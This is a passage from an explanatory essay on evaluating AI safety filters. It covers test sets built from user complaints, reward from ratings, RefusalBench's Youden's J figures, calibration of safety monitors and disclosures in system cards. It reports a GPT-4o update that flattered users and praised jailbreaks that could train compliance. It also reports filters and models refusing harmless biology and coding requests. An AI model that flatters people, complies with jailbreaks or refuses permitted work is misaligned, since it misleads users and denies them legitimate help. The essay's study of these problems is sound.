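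Anthropic does not say how much user reports contributed either. It mentions feedback from experts on the new rules, and at the end asks users to keep sharing their feedback. The company hardly needed reports to know that a filter blocking nearly all biology was blocking harmless questions, but reports could have helped it see which harmless questions people asked most, and so which exceptions to write first.

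User reports could be more useful now that the obvious errors are gone. Constantin quotes an observer who joked after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". If reviewers could reproduce that block, it would be a clear misclassification, because the revised rules are meant to let people learn about biology. A virologist's complaint would instead call for verified access.

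### Why ratings make a poor training reward

A company could skip the reviewers and train directly on users' ratings, rewarding answers that get a thumbs-up and penalising those that get a thumbs-down. This can go wrong even when every user is sincere, because people rate answers by whether they like them, and they may like answers the company should not give.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a main model in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

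Users can also rate dangerous answers highly. From each of two collections of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random. They scored the prompts with a tool that detects toxic language, and those that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the team read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS collection, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, in which users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

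The difference in toxicity was small, and most praise probably had nothing to do with jailbreaks. But a safety filter is meant to stop a very small number of requests, so praise for answers it should have blocked matters even if it is rare. A model trained to seek praise would learn from these conversations to comply with jailbreaks.

Collecting such feedback automatically adds further errors. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to look for feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found only about 36% of the messages containing feedback, and about 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. They also tried using the content of criticism, such as a request for more detail, to produce better answers for training. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

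Complaints would be an even worse reward for a safety filter than for a chatbot, because a filter trained only to reduce them would do best by never blocking anything. If the hypothetical company adopted the higher threshold from the earlier example and reporting rates stayed the same, its daily reports would fall from 200 valid and 95 invalid to 100 valid and 90 invalid. Complaints would drop by 36%, but the total cost of the filter's errors would nearly double.

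Having reviewers label the texts themselves removes this incentive. The company also has to collect plenty of forbidden requests from sources other than users' complaints, add them to the training data, and penalise the classifier heavily for missing them.

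## Using reports to build test sets

An upheld report can also help test the next version of the filter. Software developers who fix a bug usually keep the input that caused it and run it again after each later change to check that the bug has not returned. Engineers can do the same with wrongly blocked requests. A few hundred reports may be too few to retrain a classifier, but they are enough to show whether a known error has come back.

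### From report to test item

A report may contain client code, passwords or a patient's test results, and engineers may reuse a test for years, so staff first have to replace the private details. Careless redaction can remove the cause of the block, for example if staff replace a Git commit hash that triggered the filter with the word "REDACTED". An invented hash of the same length would preserve the cause. Staff can test the cleaned text on the version of the filter that blocked the original. If that version allows the text, the test item is useless.

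Staff also need to merge near-duplicates. Suppose 60 of 200 upheld reports come from a single debugging error. If all 60 go into the test set, fixing that error improves the score by 30 percentage points. If staff keep three varied examples, the set shrinks to 143 items and the same fix adds about 2 points.

Some requests are too private to keep even without names, because a description of a rare disease or an unreleased product can identify its source. The company can ask the user for permission to keep the text, but not if it has removed the user's ID from the report, as Anthropic does with thumbs feedback. Or a language model can write a new request with the same features. The model may remove spelling mistakes, pasted error messages and half-finished sentences, any of which could have contributed to the block. Staff should therefore run the new request through the old filter too, to check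 that it is still blocked.

As with training data, each harmless request needs a similar forbidden one, or a filter could pass the test by ignoring the whole topic. For a report about a one-line security fix, the forbidden request could include the same code and ask how to break into someone else's server that still runs it. The two requests should otherwise be as alike as possible, or a filter could tell them apart by something irrelevant, such as length. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) checked for such differences in *RefusalBench*, a test of how AI models handle biology requests, and found that their safer and riskier prompts did not differ significantly in length and that no technical term appeared in only one group.

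The company should report results for harmless and forbidden requests separately, because a filter that blocks everything would get half of a paired test right. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to make models' refusals more precise, used 1,539 prompts of each kind and gave the two refusal rates separately.

Engineers also have to keep test items out of the training data, since a classifier may memorise the requests it was trained on. They could assign each group of similar reports entirely to training or entirely to testing. Dividing individual reports at random wouldn't work, because two reports of the same error may be almost identical, and one could end up in each set. If retraining also reduces errors in the groups held back for testing, the classifier has learned something more general than the examples it saw.

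Choosing a threshold uses up test data in the same way. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for correcting mistaken refusals, splits its calibration data into two separate parts. It uses one part mainly to convert scores into probabilities and the other to set the thresholds. To measure how well the finished filter works, a company would need a third part that engineers had used for neither purpose.

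Finally, staff should record which version of the policy each label follows. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with a rule that lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, an activity that Fable 5's filter was designed to block. The correct label for such a test request would have changed from forbidden to harmless at launch, and a filter that correctly followed the new rule would have failed the old test.

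### Why the old filter scores 100%

A test set made only of upheld reports gives a misleading error rate, because it contains only requests that the old filter wrongly blocked. The old filter therefore fails on 100% of the set, even if it wrongly blocks only 0.1% of ordinary permitted requests. Almost any other filter will do better on the set, including one that makes more mistakes overall.

Suppose the hypothetical company tests a replacement that still makes half of the old filter's errors and adds 9,000 new ones a day:

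| | Old filter | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks that both filters make | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful blocks that only this filter makes | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Total wrongful blocks a day | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Wrongful-block rate on ordinary traffic | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Share of past reports that it blocks | 100% | about 50% |

The replacement filter increased wrongful blocks by 40%, although it appears to halve them when tested on past reports. The test set cannot include any of the replacement's 9,000 new errors, because the old filter allowed those requests and users had nothing to report.

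A test set built from past reports can show an improvement even when the classifier is no better overall. If engineers retrain the same classifier on the same data from a different random starting point, its scores will shift slightly. Some harmless requests that were just above the blocking threshold will fall below it, and others will rise above it. The past reports include only requests that were already above the threshold, so the test set counts the errors that were fixed but not the new ones.

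Weighting the reports by each group's reporting rate would give health questions their proper share of the test set, but it could not add requests that the old filter allowed.

A set of past misses has the opposite bias. The old filter caught none of them, so a new one cannot do worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a difficult test for the company's cybersecurity filter that included successful jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Such cases are useful for checking that old gaps have closed, but the filter's score on them does not measure its miss rate in daily use.

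### Three sets for three questions

The company can avoid these problems by keeping three separate sets:

| Set | Where the requests come from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Past complaints | Upheld reports, cleaned and merged | Whether known errors have returned |
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of all requests | How often the filter wrongly blocks |
| Forbidden requests | Expert testers, policy staff and confirmed misses | Which kinds of forbidden request the filter misses, and how often |

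For past complaints, a list of failures is more useful than a percentage. If a new version blocks 12 of 300 requests from old complaints, engineers can look at all 12 and decide whether each is a returning fault or an acceptable part of the safety margin. The forbidden partners of these requests can go into the third set, to test whether fixing a complaint made the filter allow a similar request that it should block.

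The random sample has to be large because wrongful blocks are rare. A sample of 10,000 requests would include about 10 wrongful blocks by the hypothetical filter, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 4 to 16. A sample of 1,000,000 would include about 1,000, with a margin of error of about 62. Reviewers would only need to read the 1,095 or so requests that the filter blocks, because a request it allows can't be a wrongful block.

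To compare two filters, engineers can run both on the same sample and have reviewers read everything that either one blocks. In the example above, that would be about 2,000 requests. The reviewers would find about 1,000 wrongful blocks by the old filter and 1,400 by the replacement, a problem that the past complaints didn't show. The company has to draw a new sample regularly because users' requests change and it may have to delete old samples.

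Forbidden requests for the test set have to come from sources other than complaints. OpenAI, for example, paid testers to look for forbidden requests that its cybersecurity filter missed. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports. OpenAI confirmed 132 of these, each after two experts agreed that it showed a miss. The company said these examples could serve as a test set. Like users' complaints, they show where the filter fails but not how often, because the testers were searching for failures. A broader set, chosen without first checking whether the filter catches each request, would give a fairer estimate of how often the filter fails on the kinds of request in that set.

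### RefusalBench and Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues released RefusalBench in May 2026, with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same protein-design task for three targets, which the team labels benign (an ordinary human protein), borderline (a protein from a dangerous pathogen) and dual-use (a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism). The team gave every prompt to 19 models five times, and other language models judged whether each answer was a refusal.

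To measure how well a model distinguishes between the levels, the team used Youden's J, a statistic that combines both kinds of error:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate here is the share of dual-use prompts that the model refuses, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it refuses. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0 (100% minus 100%), as does one that refuses nothing or refuses at random. The table shows five of the models:

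| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Overall refusal rate is a misleading measure of how careful these models are. Kimi K2.6 has the highest rate, but its J is close to 0 because it refuses benign and dual-use prompts almost equally often. Llama 3.3 70B has a similarly low J because it refuses almost nothing. Grok 4.20 refuses half as many prompts as Kimi and has the highest J of all 19 models, though it still answers almost a fifth of the dual-use prompts.

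Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave nearly identical results. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than Opus 4.6, 21 of them benign and two borderline, counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in most of five attempts. It still refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals could not improve detection there, and J fell by 65%.

This comparison avoids the problem with past reports because the team fixed the prompts before testing any model. Opus 4.6 answered some benign prompts and refused others, so the next version could have started refusing some or stopped refusing others. If both kinds of change had been equally likely, the chance that all 23 changes would be new refusals would have been about one in 8 million.

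The result probably reflects Anthropic's filter at least as much as the model. The team reached the models through their public APIs, where either the filter or the model can refuse a prompt. The team also tested 15 prompts that openly sought harm, and the ones Anthropic's API refused were blocked by a content filter. The company could have made its filter stricter without changing how the model responds.

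The value of J also depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse. RefusalBench's dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might contribute to a treatment, so some biologists would consider it an error to refuse them. When Weidener and colleagues used the 15 openly harmful prompts instead, J for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922. The figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did not change, so the finding that Opus got worse does not depend on this choice.

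J is a poor guide to choosing a threshold because it ignores how much harm each error does. It gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of wrongful blocks. In the hypothetical filter's traffic, one point is 10 forbidden requests or about 100,000 permitted ones, so J counts a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio may be reasonable for a pandemic pathogen, but it comes only from the rarity of forbidden requests. Of the three thresholds in the first section's table, the lowest has the best J, at 0.985, followed by the middle one at 0.949 and the highest at 0.800. If a miss were only 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, as it might be for simple malware, the middle threshold would do the least harm.

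RefusalBench can't show how often Claude refuses biologists in practice. Its 47 benign prompts come from templates and public protein databases, and all concern protein design. A test built from reports would be closer to real work, but it would need the same kind of matched prompts, including some that the old filter allowed.

Automated judges can introduce errors. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects models' cultural knowledge, re-examined 218,901 answers that its automated procedure had labelled as refusals and found that 36.5% probably were not. The errors were concentrated in certain models, and for one of them, correcting the labels reduced the apparent effect of safety training from 20.5% to 1.9%. A company testing only its filter can avoid this problem by using the filter's record of what it blocked, but it needs a judge if it also wants to count refusals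 by the main model.

### Calibrating on a convenient sample

The sample of ordinary traffic has to resemble the requests that the filter will screen. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. A company's claim that its filter flags 1% of harmless requests therefore means little unless the company also describes the requests it tested.

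Either collection would have seemed a reasonable choice for calibration. English messages made up 46% of the WildChat pool and 79% of the LMSYS pool. In the LMSYS pool, 28% of messages contained markers in place of personal details. The study does not establish which difference mattered. If the markers affected the scores, redacted reports could mislead a company in the same way.

The choice of pool also affects how many harmful requests a monitor misses. Of 344 harmful requests that the main model would answer if someone asked indirectly, the monitor WildGuard missed 258 with thresholds set on LMSYS and 177 with thresholds set on WildChat.

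A company might calibrate its filter on consumer chats because it is allowed to read them, then use the same threshold for business customers. If it aims for a wrongful-block rate of 0.1%, and business requests trigger the filter 2 to 3.6 times as often, as in the study, the filter would wrongly block 0.2% to 0.36% of business requests. The true multiple could be larger or smaller, since the study measured it at a different threshold and on different messages. Both of the study's pools excluded messages longer than 512 tokens, so they contained no requests like a coding session with dozens of open files.

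Past reports would be especially bad data for setting the new threshold. All the requests in them that the classifier wrongly blocked scored above the old threshold, so a new threshold that flagged only 1% of these requests would be far too high and would let through many more forbidden requests. The company should set the threshold on a random sample of its own traffic, then check the wrongful-block rate separately for each product and type of customer.

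Tests designed to measure the same thing can give conflicting results. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new safety questions for each test, compared models' results on its harmless questions with their results on XSTest. The correlation was weakly negative (−0.163), so doing well on one did not predict doing well on the other.

### What system cards disclose

Several system cards from 2025 and 2026 describe tests based on real users' requests, but these tests do not always measure wrongful blocks. In a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported results on its Production Benchmarks, which it builds from difficult real conversations. The main score is the share of answers that contain no forbidden content, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

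OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes cybersecurity test sets for the main model that combined production data with synthetic requests. The sets included both legitimate and forbidden work and did not overlap with the training data. OpenAI chose some of the requests because a classifier had flagged them, which makes the sets harder but also biases them towards the kinds of requests the classifier already flags.

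OpenAI published the filter's precision on the difficult test set that included past misses. In that test, 37.1% of the flagged user prompts and 24.1% of the flagged model responses belonged in a restricted category. Most of the flags were therefore mistaken, which OpenAI attributed to its decision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. The set also included borderline cases, so precision on ordinary traffic could be quite different. OpenAI does not mention a comparable test set of past wrongful blocks.

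Anthropic tested Fable 5 in June 2026 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy. With the filters on, the refusal rate was 0.01% through the API and 0.49% in the Claude.ai app. These rates are consistent with the near-total refusals on biology and cybersecurity that *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports, because Anthropic's test covered many subjects that the new filters did not target. The test also counted requests that the model declined to engage with, so it may not have counted blocked requests that Opus 4.8 answered as a fallback.

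Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards.

Anthropic built a test of wrongful blocks for Fable 5.1 from production traffic. It sampled cybersecurity-related requests to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The requests came from users of other models, so the test set was not limited to work that Fable 5 had already blocked. That makes it better evidence of improvement than a set of complaints would be. The test still depends on how the language model classified sessions as defensive, and it does not cover biology or everyday requests.

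A second test, on finding vulnerabilities, used traffic that Anthropic's automated monitoring had picked out, so it could not include requests the monitoring missed. Anthropic says it analysed this traffic using a method that preserves users' privacy, but does not explain in its description whether users can refuse to let their requests become test items.

Neither company mentions user reports as a source in its description of these tests. Reports may still have contributed, since OpenAI's production data could include conversations that users complained about. The companies also don't publish the figures needed to estimate a wrongful-block rate on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are deliberately difficult, and Anthropic's September tests cover only cybersecurity. Anthropic could make its defensive-coding result much more informative by publishing the number of sessions,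 their share of all traffic, and how often human experts agreed with the automated labels.
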